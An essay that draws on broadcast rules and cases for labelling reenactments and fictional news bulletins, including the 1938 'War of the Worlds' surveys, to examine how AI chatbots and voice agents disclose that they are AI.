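# What Broadcasting Rules on Disclosing Reenactments Suggest for How AI Systems Identify Themselves

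## What a disclosure has to do

A disclosure is a notice that content is staged or artificial, or that the other party to a conversation is an AI system. Broadcasters have long given such notices for acted scenes and invented news. Companies that make chatbots and voice agents now give them too, and since 2 August 2026 EU law has required many of them to do so. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the rules. In both fields, people can receive a notice as planned and still misunderstand what they are watching or talking to.

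Suppose a television documentary follows a former criminal who has found a job. The job interview that changed his life took place before filming began, so the director has him act it out again with his employer and puts the word "Reconstruction" in a corner of the screen. (*Reenactment, Reconstruction, and Docudrama*, a chapter of the textbook *Directing the Documentary*, uses the job interview to illustrate why film-makers restage events.) Now suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a customer, phones a restaurant during a busy lunch to book a table for four on Friday. Its voice sounds human. Its first sentence includes the words "I'm an AI assistant", but the waiter is reaching for a pen and may not take them in.

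The viewer and the waiter both received a notice, but that does not mean either of them understood it. Discussing the difference requires some terms.

### The terms

A reenactment is a staged version of a real event, made for the camera or microphone; British broadcasters usually call it a reconstruction. The Independent, reporting on British documentaries, described producers who restage events "that they believe to have taken place". The grounds for that belief vary. A restaged job interview might be based on a recording, one man's memory or the director's guess, and the textbook chapter treats reconstruction as a form of conjecture. Channel 4, the British broadcaster, wants its programme makers to make clear to the audience whether they are watching a dramatised documentary, which claims to be a faithful reconstruction with the journalistic rigour of a factual documentary, or a drama merely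 inspired by real events. A one-word caption does not make that distinction, because it tells viewers only that actors or participants performed the scene, not how much of it happened.

Simulated news presents invented events in the form of a news broadcast, as the 1938 American radio play about a Martian invasion famously did. A viewer who misses the notice makes a larger mistake with simulated news than with a reenactment, because a reenactment is based on a real event. In *Section two* (2021), the British regulator Ofcom requires broadcasters to leave "no reasonable possibility" of the audience mistaking simulated news for real news. The rule specifies the result but not how to achieve it, so a broadcaster might comply with a caption, a spoken announcement, or perhaps just a newsreader whom everybody knows as a comedian.

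A synthetic voice is speech that a computer generates, whether or not it copies a real person. The term covers both the flat voice of an old satellite navigation unit and a voice that no listener could tell from a human's. A person may still choose the words, as when someone who has lost the power of speech talks through a synthetic voice. A human agent in a call centre, meanwhile, may read out sentences that an AI system wrote. Listeners who are correctly told that a voice is computer-generated can therefore still be wrong about whether they are talking to an AI.

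A persona is a name, character or role that an AI system presents to the people it talks to, such as "Anna from reservations" or a late-night radio host with a home town and a favourite band. It need not imitate a real person. A deep fake is an image, sound or video that AI has made or altered and that would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission counts realistic AI-generated personas among the "persons" a deep fake can depict, as long as such a person could plausibly exist. That seems right, because a listener who takes Anna for a human is equally mistaken whether or not a real Anna ever worked there.

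Self-identification means that an AI system tells the person it deals with that it is an AI, either unprompted or when asked. The Commission expects agents that make bookings or negotiate to also say on whose behalf they are acting. A waiter taking a booking by phone, for example, could use both facts, because knowing that the caller is an AI does not tell him who the table is for.

### From notice to understanding

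Research on safety warnings suggests a way to divide the problem into stages. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) reviewed studies of workplace warnings and organised them by the stages of a communication model. A source sends a message through a channel, and the receiver has to switch attention to it, hold attention long enough to extract the information, and understand it. Beliefs and attitudes come next, then motivation. A later diagram of the model, reprinted in *Communicating Risks and Benefits*, puts memory alongside comprehension and ends with behaviour. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012), which covers how people respond to environmental hazards and disasters, also places reception, attention and comprehension before everything else a person does with a warning.

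Applied to disclosure, these models suggest five steps. First, the person has to be present when the notice appears. A late joiner, someone who begins watching, listening or talking after the opening notice, misses it however good it is. Second, the person has to notice it, which a viewer watching the actors' faces may not do. Third, they have to understand the words, and "virtual assistant" could describe a chatbot or a human secretary who works from home. Fourth, they have to apply the words to the right content. Fifth, they have to remember the notice when they decide something, such as whether to believe the former criminal's account or read out a card number.

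The warning models don't include the fourth step, applying the words to the right content, as a separate stage, probably because a warning about a machine is usually fixed to that machine. A documentary, however, may cut from archive film to a staged scene and back within a minute, and a viewer who understands the label "Reconstruction" can still mistake the archive film for acting, or the acting for archive film. Similarly, a caller who hears "this service uses AI" may conclude that software is transcribing the call while a person does the talking. Someone who hears "I'm an AI" in a warm, human-sounding voice and takes it for a joke also fails at this step, because they know what the words mean but don't apply them to the speaker.

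The warning models go beyond comprehension to motivation and behaviour because a warning about flying metal fails unless somebody puts on the goggles. A disclosure can succeed without changing what anyone does. A waiter who learns that the caller is a machine, for example, may be quite happy to take the booking. The aim is comprehension, meaning a correct belief about what one is seeing, hearing or talking to, and researchers can measure it by asking people or testing them. A disclosure that its audience did not notice, understand or use is a nominal notice, though it may still satisfy a rule.

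Small losses at each step add up quickly. This table illustrates the effect with invented figures for an audience of 1,000 viewers and a single caption at the start of a restaged scene.

| Step | Share who pass it (invented) | Viewers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Present when the caption appears | 75% | 750 |
| Notice it | 80% | 600 |
| Understand the words | 90% | 540 |
| Apply them to the right content | 80% | 432 |
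| Remember them when deciding something | 75% | 324 |

Each percentage is a share of the viewers who passed the step before, so the share who get all the way through is the product of the five:

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.324

Although each step loses at most a quarter of the people who reach it, the caption informs fewer than a third of the audience. The broadcaster would still have accurate records showing that the caption ran at the right time and size.

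The same arithmetic shows roughly which improvements would help most. If the broadcaster finds a wording so plain that everyone who notices the caption understands it, the total rises from 324 to 360. If it instead keeps the old wording but shows the caption again later in the scene, so that 95% of viewers are present for at least one showing, the total rises to 410. If the later showing also helps viewers remember, so that 90% of those who reach the last step do, the total is about 492. For 900 viewers out of 1,000 to pass five equally hard steps, each step would have to keep about 98% of them.

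These calculations probably overstate the improvements. They hold the other percentages fixed, but viewers who miss the first caption and see the second may be only half watching, and could well forget it sooner. Viewers also don't all go through the steps in order. Someone might see the caption without understanding it, then realize what it meant ten minutes later when the same actor appears as a different person.

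Some of the 676 viewers whom the caption did not inform will still know that the scene is staged, because a camera could hardly have been in the room. If a survey found that 500 of the 1,000 viewers knew this, a researcher could not attribute all 500 to the caption. Measuring the caption's effect requires a similar group who watched the scene without it.

### The choices open to a rule-maker

Anyone who writes a disclosure rule, or designs a notice to comply with one, has about six decisions to make, and each affects some of the five steps more than others.

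The most obvious choice is whether a notice comes before the content, at its start, during it or after it. An early notice lets people interpret everything that follows in light of it, but they have longer to forget it. A notice just before a decision will still be fresh in the person's mind, but by then they have already formed an impression. The booking agent could identify itself in its opening words, just before the waiter confirms the table, or both.

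Placement is where the notice appears relative to what it describes. A broadcaster can put a caption over the restaged scene itself, or put the information in the opening titles or a printed programme guide. For AI systems, the Commission does not accept a notice that people can easily overlook in normal use, and gives as examples a line in a manual and a statement under layers of menus. Placement affects whether people notice the disclosure. It also affects the fourth step, because a label that appears only during the restaged shots shows viewers which shots it covers.

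A disclosure can be repeated in two ways. A persistent label, such as a word in the corner of the screen, stays perceptible for as long as the staged or artificial content lasts. A reminder returns at intervals or after a set event, such as an advertising break or a change of role. Both can reach people who join late, but people may also stop noticing them. The Commission mentions "banner blindness", the habit of no longer seeing a notice that is always there.

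The wording of a notice can be accurate but uninformative. The Commission considers a generic reference to an "assistant" too ambiguous to serve as a disclosure by itself. It also rejects statements like "this system uses LLMs", which name the technology (large language models, the software behind most chatbots) but leave users to infer that no human is answering them. Plain wording can also be uninformative if it omits the scope. For example, if only two scenes in a programme are staged, "contains reconstructions" doesn't tell viewers how much of it is staged.

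A rule-maker also has to decide whether a disclosure should be seen, heard or both. Using both reaches people who are listening from another room or watching with the sound off, but it interrupts more. Ofcom already has a model for this in its rule on flashing images. Where a broadcaster justifiably shows such images and they could affect viewers with photosensitive epilepsy, it should give an adequate spoken warning and, if appropriate, a written one, at the start of the programme or item.

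The remaining choice is whether to require a label at all, since a familiar convention may already tell the audience that something is not real. Viewers know without a caption that the characters in a soap opera are fictional. The Commission allows for something like this. When it considers whether a deep fake is evidently satire or fiction, it looks at the style (irony and exaggeration, for instance), where the work appears, and what the audience expects. A convention has an advantage over an opening notice because it usually runs throughout the work, so people who join late see it too. But it works only for people who know it. Ofcom's account of context includes the likely expectations of the audience and, separately, the effect of material on viewers or listeners "who may come across it unawares", and the two can conflict.

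Conventions can also make a notice less effective. Simulated news uses the desk, theme music and urgent reporter's tone that audiences have learned to associate with real events. A human-sounding synthetic voice has a similar effect on the phone, where for about a century a voice that paused and said "um" belonged to a person. A robotic voice would have given the waiter a clue with every word, and the Commission treats whether a voice sounds robotic or human as relevant to whether it is obvious that the speaker is an AI. When the voice sounds human, a brief disclosure has to counteract a misleading cue that lasts for the whole call.

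### A broadcast and a conversation

Every viewer of the restaged interview gets the same caption for the same number of seconds. Because a broadcast is one-way, the broadcaster can't see who has just switched on or who has misread the caption, and a viewer who wonders whether the scene is real can't ask.

The booking call is an interaction in the Commission's sense, a two-way exchange "with a genuine conversational or responsive character". The waiter can ask "Sorry, are you a real person?" and get an answer, though whether it is true depends on how the company built the system. The agent can also repeat its notice in Spanish, simplify it for a child, or give it again when the manager takes over the phone. Because the notice can differ from call to call, a company that wants to know what people were told has to examine many conversations, whereas a broadcaster could replay one tape.

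The two notices also differ in who gives them. The broadcaster adds the caption from outside the scene, so neither the former criminal nor his employer speaks it. On the phone, the AI caller usually gives the notice about itself. The waiter also has to respond while he is still taking the notice in. He is checking Friday's bookings and may commit a table within a minute, whereas a viewer can watch the whole documentary without deciding anything.

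Whether someone is in a conversation or hearing a broadcast depends on whether they talk with the speaker or only listen, even if the speaker is a machine. A radio presenter with a synthetic voice and an invented persona is still part of a broadcast as long as the audience can only listen. If the station lets listeners phone in and talk to the presenter, the callers are in a conversation, and everyone else is still listening to a broadcast.

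## Fictional news bulletins in the United States, Belgium and Georgia

At least three broadcasters have presented an invented emergency as news and frightened part of the audience despite a notice that it was fictional. On 30 October 1938 the American radio network CBS carried "The War of the Worlds", a play in which Martians land in New Jersey. On 13 December 2006 RTBF, the public broadcaster of French-speaking Belgium, interrupted its evening schedule to report that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of the country, had declared independence. On 13 March 2010 Imedi, a private television channel in Georgia, ran a report of a Russian invasion.

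The three broadcasters gave their notices at different times. CBS announced its play at the start and did not repeat the announcement for more than half an hour. RTBF opened with an ambiguous caption and showed a clear one about half an hour in. Imedi explained its report before it began but showed no caption while it ran. Someone who tuned in ten minutes late would have found no immediate explanation on any of them.

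The American broadcast deserves the closest look, because researchers asked its listeners both when they had tuned in and what they had believed.

### Four announcements in an hour

Orson Welles, then 23, directed the Mercury Theatre on the Air, a series of radio plays that CBS broadcast on Sundays from 8 to 9 p.m. For this broadcast, the writer Howard Koch moved H. G. Wells's novel from England to New Jersey and told the first part mostly through news bulletins. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, everyone at the first rehearsal found the script dull and thought only the newscast style could save it.

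In the transcript of The Mercury Theatre on the Air's *War of the Worlds*, an announcer opens by briefly naming the network, Welles, his company and the novel, and then introduces Welles. He doesn't use the word "play", "drama" or "fiction". Listeners who knew neither the book nor the Mercury Theatre's Sunday programs had to work out that the broadcast was fiction from the word "Theatre" and an author's name.

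Welles then spoke briefly as a narrator looking back on the invasion. A weather report followed, then dance music from a hotel, then bulletins about Mars. About 12 minutes into the hour, a flaming object fell on a New Jersey farm. Around 8:31, a supposed Secretary of the Interior appealed for calm. A few minutes later, the last announcer died on the roof of the broadcasting building while poison gas spread over New York.

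The second notice came only after that, at about 8:35. The network's announcer told listeners they were hearing "an original dramatization" of the novel, which was plainer than the opening. CBS gave this notice because a station break was scheduled, not to calm listeners. Callers had already swamped its switchboards, and Davidson Taylor, who supervised the broadcast, had instructions to interrupt the play immediately, but the break was less than a minute away. A third announcement followed the break. Welles gave the fourth at the end of the hour, when he dropped his character and compared the play to jumping out of a bush and saying boo. Later that night, CBS told the public it had made clear four times that the play was fiction.

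The four notices in sixty minutes averaged one every 15 minutes, but a listener who tuned in at 8:12, as the meteorite fell, had to wait about 23 minutes for the next one and heard nearly all the frightening material in between. Lowery and De Fleur believe that most of those who panicked had left their radios by 8:35. They give no count to support "most", but some listeners certainly did switch off. Potter (2003), in *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"*, examined the public's letters to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator. One came from a 12-year-old boy in Illinois, who had enjoyed about half of the play before his mother and sister became frightened and he had to turn it off. If his estimate is right, his family missed the second announcement by a few minutes.

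### Late listeners and what they believed

Most of the evidence about the audience comes from the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), he used two surveys to try to explain why people had believed such an improbable story. CBS had interviewers question 920 listeners around the country in the week after the broadcast. About six weeks later, the American Institute of Public Opinion, George Gallup's polling organisation, questioned several thousand adults, including people in small towns and in homes without a telephone, whom the ratings firms did not regularly reach.

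The radio trade magazine *Broadcasting* published an extract from the book as *Lessons from The 'Mars Invasion'* (1940). In the CBS survey, 42% of listeners had tuned in late, and in the Institute's survey 61% had. The extract gives two figures for the CBS listeners who heard the play from the beginning and still took it for news, "12%" and "54 persons". These don't fit a survey of 920 people, since 54 is only 6% of 920.

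The table in Cantril's book, which Lowery and De Fleur reprint, clears this up. It covers 460 people, half of the 920. Of these, 269 had listened from the beginning and 191 had tuned in late, which gives the 42%. The 54 early listeners who took the play for news are 12% of all 460 but 20% of the 269. *Hadley Cantril a Robert K. Merton* (Jeřábek, 1996), a Czech review of the research, also gives the rate among early listeners as 20%. It is unclear why the other half of the sample is missing. Perhaps the interviewers asked only some people both questions, or many answers were unusable.

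The book prints percentages for each group and totals for all 460, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| What CBS's listeners thought | Heard it from the beginning | Tuned in late | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was news | 54 (20%) | 121 (63%) | 175 (38%) |
| It was a play | 215 (80%) | 70 (37%) | 285 (62%) |
| Total | 269 | 191 | 460 |

Listeners who tuned in late were about three times as likely to mistake the play for news, and they made up 121 of the 175 people who did.

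The Institute's figures allow a rougher version of the same calculation. In its survey, 35% of listeners had heard the play from the beginning, 61% had tuned in late and 4% couldn't remember. The 28% of the sample who had thought it was news consisted of 4% who had listened from the beginning and 24% who had tuned in late or couldn't remember. The belief rate among early listeners was therefore 4 ÷ 35, or about 11%. Among late listeners, it was between 33% (20 ÷ 61), if all of those who couldn't remember had believed the broadcast, and 39% (24 ÷ 61), if none had.

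The two surveys differ widely on how many people took the play for news (38% against 28%) and how many tuned in late. In both, though, late listeners were about three times as likely as early ones to believe it.

Late listeners in the CBS survey were about three times as likely as early listeners to take the play for news. If missing the announcement explains that whole difference, an opening notice that reached everybody would have roughly halved the number of people who were wrong. About 38 of the 191 late listeners would have taken the play for news instead of 121, and the total would have fallen from 175 to about 92.

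But besides the announcement, the late listeners also missed Welles's narration, which treats the invasion as past, and the slow opening minutes. Two-thirds of those in the CBS survey had been turning the dial with no particular programme in mind. Many came from the week's most popular show, which starred the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen and ran at the same time on another network. They went looking for something else when Bergen brought on an unpopular singer at about 8:12. Others, 19% of late listeners in the CBS survey and 21% in the Institute's, tuned in because somebody suggested it. In some cases a frightened friend or relative had phoned them, so they already thought the news was real when they switched on.

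About 12% of the 191 late listeners in the CBS survey had meant to hear Welles from the beginning and misjudged the time. They missed the announcement but knew they were tuning in to a play. If few of them took it for news, that would suggest that expecting a play protects people about as well as hearing a notice does. But this group had only about 23 people, too few to show much either way.

Cantril concluded that tuning in late is a normal part of listening. A newspaper reader sees the same front page at noon as at eight, but a radio listener who tunes in late misses any announcement already made. He suggested that in a national emergency, stations might have to word even true reports so that late listeners could understand them without becoming frightened.

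### Early listeners who still took it for news

It is harder to explain why the 54 people who heard the play from the beginning thought it was news. Cantril found two main reasons.

Thirty-three of them, or 61%, thought that a genuine bulletin had interrupted the play. They had tuned in for the Mercury Theatre, heard the announcement and apparently understood it. But they thought it covered only the dance music and what came before, and assumed that the news flashes came from outside the play. In terms of the five steps, they got the words right but applied them to the wrong content.

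This was a reasonable mistake in October 1938. For weeks American stations had been interrupting their schedules with reports on the Munich crisis, in which Hitler threatened to go to war over part of Czechoslovakia. The New York Times reported the day after the broadcast that the play's bulletins used the same technique radio had used for real events (reprinted in Old Radio Times, 2013). Listeners had learned from experience that an urgent voice interrupting a programme was not part of it. As Cantril pointed out, it was more usual to treat such a report as irrelevant to the play than as part of it.

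The other reason was inattention, which Cantril attributes to about 10% of the 54, or five or six people. (Lowery and De Fleur give 10% of everyone who heard the beginning, which would be 27 people, but the extract is Cantril's own text and seems more reliable.) These people had the radio tuned to CBS but started listening only when something caught their interest. One group was playing cards with guests. Stations filled the start of each hour with identifications and advertising, so many people had learned to ignore it and could miss a notice placed there.

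The two reasons account for about 38 or 39 of the 54 and leave some 15 unexplained. They also need different remedies. Repeating the announcement, or making it louder, would have helped the card players but done less for the 33, who had already heard it. Someone would have had to tell them during the bulletins that the bulletins were part of the play. The network announcer could have done this by interrupting every five minutes, but that would have ruined the drama, which may be why nobody in 1938 seems to have considered it. Television can avoid this problem by keeping a caption on the screen while the actors talk.

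### How people checked

A person who misses a notice can still find out the truth in other ways. Some listeners noticed that events were moving too fast. Characters travelled 20 miles in a couple of minutes, and in about 45 minutes of airtime the Martians left their planet, landed, beat the army and occupied large parts of the country. One listener recognised it as the sort of story that appeared in the magazine *Amazing Stories*. Others looked up the programme in a newspaper or tried another station.

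These checks worked for people who were already suspicious but often failed for others. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1954) reprints part of Cantril's study, in which nearly two-thirds of the people whose checks had failed had looked out of the window or gone outdoors. One saw a street full of cars and concluded that people were fleeing, while another saw no cars and concluded that wrecked roads had jammed the traffic. A listener who found church music on another station thought people were worshipping as they waited to die.

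Cantril explained this through what he called a standard of judgment, the frame into which a person fits new information. Once listeners had taken the broadcast for news, they interpreted almost anything as support for it. One man, who heard repeatedly on the radio that the invaders came from Mars, decided that the announcer was ignorant and that Hitler had sent them. The wait until 8:35 therefore gave people time to form an explanation that a later notice then had to overcome.

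These stories come from Cantril's 135 interviews, and they illustrate mistakes listeners made without showing how common each mistake was. His team chose 107 of the 135 people because the broadcast had frightened them, and all of them lived in or near New Jersey, where the broadcast had the Martians land.

### The dispute over the panic

For decades people remembered the broadcast as the night America panicked, and Cantril's estimate is one reason. It takes three steps. The ratings suggested an audience of about 4 million and the Institute's survey about 9 million adults, so Cantril settled on 6 million as a cautious figure. Of the Institute's listeners, 28% had thought the play was news, which gives about 1.7 million people. And 70% of those were "frightened or disturbed":

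6 million × 0.28 × 0.70 ≈ 1.2 million

Starting from 4 million gives about 800,000 instead, and 9 million gives nearly 1.8 million. The last step also groups people who felt uneasy with people who ran into the street.

Two media historians, Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow, argue that the panic was largely a myth. Socolow made an early version of this argument in a 2008 article, reproduced in Serendip's *Notes Towards Day 27 (Tues, Apr. 24)*. He found no deaths or suicides traceable to the broadcast. Emergency-room visits did not rise, and calls to the police increased only in a few places. He also objected to how Cantril handled his own numbers. Nearly three in four listeners in the Institute's survey knew that the play was fiction. Cantril treated the remaining 28% as a minimum because he thought many people were probably too ashamed to admit their mistake, though he conceded that others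 may have claimed to have heard the broadcast when they had only heard about it.

The two historians later made the stronger claim that "almost nobody was fooled", quoted in Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated 'War of the Worlds' panic*. Their main evidence, which KCUR (2013) quotes from their Slate article, is a ratings survey from the night of the broadcast. The firm C. E. Hooper telephoned 5,000 households and asked what they were listening to. Only 2% named the play, Welles or something else that pointed to CBS, and nobody answered "a news broadcast". In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (2018), Pooley and Socolow estimate, on a generous reading of recent research, that fewer than 50 people were frightened enough to flee outside.

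On this account, newspapers inflated the story because radio was taking their advertising. PBS NewsHour's *The legend of the 'War of the Worlds'* (2013) quotes a New York Times editorial of 1 November 1938 that lectured radio on its "adult responsibilities". The editorial suited the newspaper's interests, but its specific complaint, that CBS had presented fiction in exactly the manner of real news, was accurate.

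The historians are persuasive about the panic, but less so when they argue that hardly anyone took the play for news. Hooper's 2% comes to about 100 households, which were asked what they were listening to, not whether they thought it was real. Someone who answered "CBS" could have believed every word, and a household that was running for the car or telephoning relatives would not have picked up. Even so, if more than a quarter of listeners had thought that Martians were attacking, I would expect at least a few of the 100 households to have mentioned news. None did, which is a reason to suspect that the later surveys overstated belief.

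Cantril's surveys contain data on listeners who heard about the broadcast and tuned in midway, although KCUR also reports the argument that no data support this idea. Among late listeners, 19% in the CBS survey and 21% in the Institute's had acted on a suggestion to tune in. They made up a small but not negligible share of all respondents, about 8% of the CBS sample and 13% of the Institute's.

The finding about late listeners does not depend on whether there was a panic. It compares belief rates within the audience, so it would hold for an audience of 2 million or 12 million, and it concerns what people believed rather than whether they fled. It has other weaknesses. People embarrassed by their reaction could say they had missed the beginning, and some may have said so without quite lying. CBS paid for one survey and stood to benefit if the listeners who were fooled were those who had missed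 its announcements. Socolow notes that scholars can't examine CBS's original data. The Institute had no such stake, and its survey gives the same ratio, although its respondents would also have been tempted to say they had tuned in late.

It is fairly safe to say that late listeners were much more likely to take the play for news, partly because they missed the announcement, though how much this contributed is unknown. Some people who listened from the beginning also seem to have been mistaken, between a ninth and a fifth of them if the surveys are right. Changing the timing of the opening notice would not have helped them, because they were already listening when it aired.

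### Belgium: a caption with two readings

In 2006, RTBF's viewers were watching an ordinary current affairs programme when a familiar newsreader interrupted to say that the Flemish parliament had declared independence. Reporters spoke from the streets, and real politicians gave their reactions. A news interruption had also misled Cantril's 33 early listeners in 1938, but that one came inside a play that an announcer had introduced. RTBF interrupted a genuine programme, so even viewers who had been watching all evening had heard no earlier announcement.

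The broadcast opened with the caption "Ceci n'est peut-être pas une fiction", or "This may not be fiction". The line plays on the words beneath Magritte's painting of a pipe, and some viewers might have taken it as a hint that the report was invented. Read literally, however, it means that the report may be true. Viewers who missed the caption therefore lost very little, and those who read it carefully could have ended up more mistaken than those who didn't.

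About half an hour into the programme, after the minister responsible for broadcasting had intervened, RTBF displayed an unambiguous message that it was fiction. Viewers had spent that half hour telephoning one another and the broadcaster. A caption reaches only people who are still watching, so those who had turned off the television to ring a relative had the same problem as the boy's family in Illinois.

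CBS and RTBF thus corrected their audiences after a similar interval, but the delays had different causes. CBS gave two adequate notices with a long gap between them. RTBF's notice was on the screen at the right moment but was badly worded. Showing its opening caption, "This may not be fiction", more often would not have helped viewers who tuned in late, because the wording would have been just as ambiguous each time.

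### Georgia: a clear notice, once

In its report, Imedi showed Russian forces moving on Tbilisi, the capital, and announced that the president, Mikheil Saakashvili, was dead. It used footage from the war Russia and Georgia had fought in August 2008, nineteen months earlier. Georgians found such an attack easy to believe, much as Americans in October 1938 had been expecting bad news from Europe. So many people called one another that they overloaded the mobile networks.

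Unlike RTBF, Imedi had a presenter explain before the report began that it was a simulation of events that might happen. But the report itself carried no caption, so anyone who switched on after the introduction saw what looked like a news bulletin. A sceptical viewer looking for signs of acting would have found none, because the report used archive film of real soldiers and tanks as if it were current.

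The Georgian broadcasters' code requires a caption on simulated material of this kind, and the regulator, the Georgian National Communications Commission, found that Imedi had breached the code by leaving it out. The spoken introduction did not excuse the channel. This is a sensible rule for television. A caption informs viewers who tune in late, so nobody has to estimate how many there are. It also prevents the mistake Cantril's 33 made, because it shows viewers that the bulletin is invented. The broadcaster loses little except some suspense. A caption would still not help people listening from another room, and there could be a fair number of them when someone is reading out news of an invasion.

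### The American rules

The United States did not respond to "The War of the Worlds" by requiring on-air labels for fiction. Its current rule on hoaxes dates from the early 1990s and grew out of a series of radio stunts. The FCC's *Amendment of Part 73 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1991) lists several. A station in Pasadena had broadcast a false murder confession, and one in Providence had falsely reported that an on-duty employee had been shot. Both hoaxes diverted police from real work. In an older case, a station staged the kidnapping of its disc jockey, refused to call off the hoax when the police asked, and lost its licence.

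The FCC wanted a penalty between a reprimand and the loss of a licence, but it worried about going too far. Commissioner James Quello asked for a rule that would not prevent the broadcast of "The War of the Worlds", which he called a classic. The FCC had already observed in 1985 that a station might breach the commission's general policies if it aired such a programme without announcing that it was fictional.

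The rule is section 73.1217 of the FCC's regulations, and Code of Federal Regulations' *Broadcast hoaxes* (2024) has the current text. A station may not broadcast false information about a crime or a catastrophe if three conditions all hold:

1. The station knows that the information is false.
2. It is foreseeable that the broadcast will cause substantial public harm.
3. The broadcast does directly cause substantial public harm.

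The harm has to begin immediately, and it has to consist of actual damage to property or to public health or safety, or of drawing police and other safety services away from their duties. Fear alone doesn't count. If a million listeners had been frightened but had called no one, the third condition would probably not have been met.

Disclaimers matter because of the second condition. The rule presumes that a programme with a disclaimer does not pose foreseeable harm if the disclaimer "clearly characterizes the program as a fiction" and the station presents it in a way that is "reasonable under the circumstances". This presumption is something close to a defence, and it gives stations much more than the FCC offered in its 1991 draft. There the FCC proposed only that a disclaimer should not count as evidence that the station had foreseen harm, because stations might otherwise avoid giving one.

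The first test concerns wording, and RTBF's opening caption would clearly fail it. The American rule would not have covered the Belgian programme anyway, because a secession is probably neither a crime nor a catastrophe. Imedi's introduction would probably pass. The CBS opening is harder to judge, because the announcer named a theatre company and a novel but never called the programme fiction. The phrase "original dramatization" at 8:35 is better, but most of the frightening material had already aired by then.

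The second test could cover timing and placement, but its text mentions neither. It doesn't specify how many announcements a station must make or how far apart, and it doesn't require a caption on television. A station could argue that one clear sentence at the start is reasonable, and a regulator could answer that it isn't for a half-hour of simulated bulletins, when people are known to tune in late. Cantril's figures would support the regulator. The British rule on simulated news depends instead on whether the audience could reasonably mistake the programme for news, so a station can't satisfy it merely by showing that it made an announcement.

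The FCC's rule on station contests, which comes just before its hoax rule, provides for listeners who tune in late. A station that discloses the contest terms on air must give a reasonable number of "periodic broadcast disclosures", and one that posts them on a website must keep announcing where to find them. American listeners who tune in partway through a broadcast therefore have a firmer right to hear the rules of a contest than to hear that a reported invasion is fictional.

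A separate and older rule, section 73.1208, applies to recorded material in which time is of special significance, or which a station actively tries to present as happening during the broadcast. The station must announce in clear, commonly understood terms that the material is taped, filmed or recorded. On television, the announcement can be spoken or shown on screen. Advertisements, promotions and public service announcements are exempt.

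The wording requirement rules out phrases that only broadcasters understand. The timing requirement is weaker, because the announcement is required only at the beginning. The rule also covers only the false impression that recorded material is live. The Mercury Theatre performed its play live, so the rule would not have applied to it. Imedi's war footage fits the rule much better. If an American station had presented footage from 2008 as that evening's events, it would have had to announce that the footage was recorded, but a viewer who switched on a minute later would have missed the announcement and still seen tanks on the road to the capital.

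## Reenactments in American television news and the test of labelling them

Neither of these American rules covers how a news programme should label a scene it has staged. In 1989 the television networks had their own guidelines for that, but one evening in July ABC News failed to follow its own for about ten seconds.

### The Bloch report

On 21 July 1989, ABC's *World News Tonight* reported that the American diplomat Felix Bloch was under investigation for espionage. According to the correspondent, John McWethy, intelligence sources had a videotape of Bloch passing a briefcase in Vienna to an agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. ABC illustrated this with two grainy black-and-white stills of the handover. They looked like frames from the tape, but ABC's technicians had made them.

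ABC's guidelines required the word "simulation" over such pictures. According to the trade magazine *Broadcasting* (1989), ABC sent the programme out at 6:30 and 7 p.m., and during the first feed an associate director did not press the right button until the report had moved on to a street scene in Vienna. ABC noticed the mistake and put the caption on both pictures for the 7 p.m. feed. The newsmagazine *20/20* then accidentally used the uncorrected version at 10 p.m., so two of the three showings that evening lacked the label.

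Viewers of the first feed had good reason to think the pictures were real, since the report was about a tape of this handover. Because the caption came late, someone who read "simulation" over the street scene could also have concluded that ABC had staged the street scene and that the handover was genuine. Cantril's 33 listeners in 1938 also applied a notice to the wrong part of a broadcast, but the timing of ABC's caption made this an easy mistake to make.

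The 7 p.m. viewers saw a correct label, but they couldn't tell from its one word whether anyone at ABC had seen the real tape, or how the technicians had decided where the two figures should stand. The handover was an allegation against a man under investigation, and the pictures may have added details that the sources never supplied.

On Monday's programme the anchor, Peter Jennings, said that ABC had not labelled the simulation "as clearly or as quickly" as it should have. He blamed a production error and said ABC was sorry if it had misled anyone. Richard Wald, a senior vice-president of ABC News, also regretted the error but did not think it was "the end of the world". While both men were apologising for a late caption, Ben Bagdikian, a media critic and former dean of the journalism school at Berkeley, objected to the technique itself and called reenactments "pure poison".

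Some of the people who saw the pictures on Friday, especially on *20/20*, would have missed Jennings's apology on Monday. Later accounts also simplified the case. Deborah Potter's *Viewer Beware* (2004), a column on misleading practices in television news, describes grainy footage that ABC did not label, but doesn't mention the late caption or the corrected feed. This omission suggests that broadcasters get little credit for adding a label after the pictures have aired.

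### What NBC and CBS did

*Broadcasting* reported that all the networks used simulations under strict guidelines, but not often. ABC's news executives could not remember the last time they had used one. That same year, however, NBC News and CBS News used actors to re-create events in regular news programmes, NBC in the magazine series *Yesterday, Today & Tomorrow* and CBS in *Saturday Night With Connie Chung*.

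NBC was the first to give up re-creations in news. In November 1989 it announced that its news division would stop using them and that its entertainment division would take over the series, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NBC to Drop News Show Re-Creations* (1989). Michael Gartner, the president of NBC News, said that he was proud of the programmes, but that if re-creations confused viewers, the answer was to abandon them in news.

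The decision apparently followed research showing that viewers were confused. The research is closer to evidence of what viewers understood than anything ABC offered, but it comes from an interested party. Former television news executives had been attacking the technique, and Tom Ross, a senior vice-president of NBC News, conceded that their criticism had influenced the decision. He also said the research covered viewers' reactions to re-creations across the industry, so it does not show how well NBC had labelled its own.

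CBS had no plans to stop using reenactments. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Just the Facts, Please* praised NBC and scolded CBS, arguing that actors who stage events under the guise of presenting facts virtually remove the line between news and entertainment.

Moving the NBC series to another division changed who made it, but the re-creations were to continue, and viewers can't see which division makes a programme. A survey from that August suggests that viewers did not separate news from entertainment as the networks did. Times Mirror (1989), a newspaper company that regularly polled the public about the news, asked people whether various programmes were mainly news or mainly entertainment. Half chose news for *America's Most Wanted*, a Fox series built on reenactments of crimes, and 28% chose entertainment. Among people under 30, 65% called it news, compared with 41% of those aged 50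 or over.

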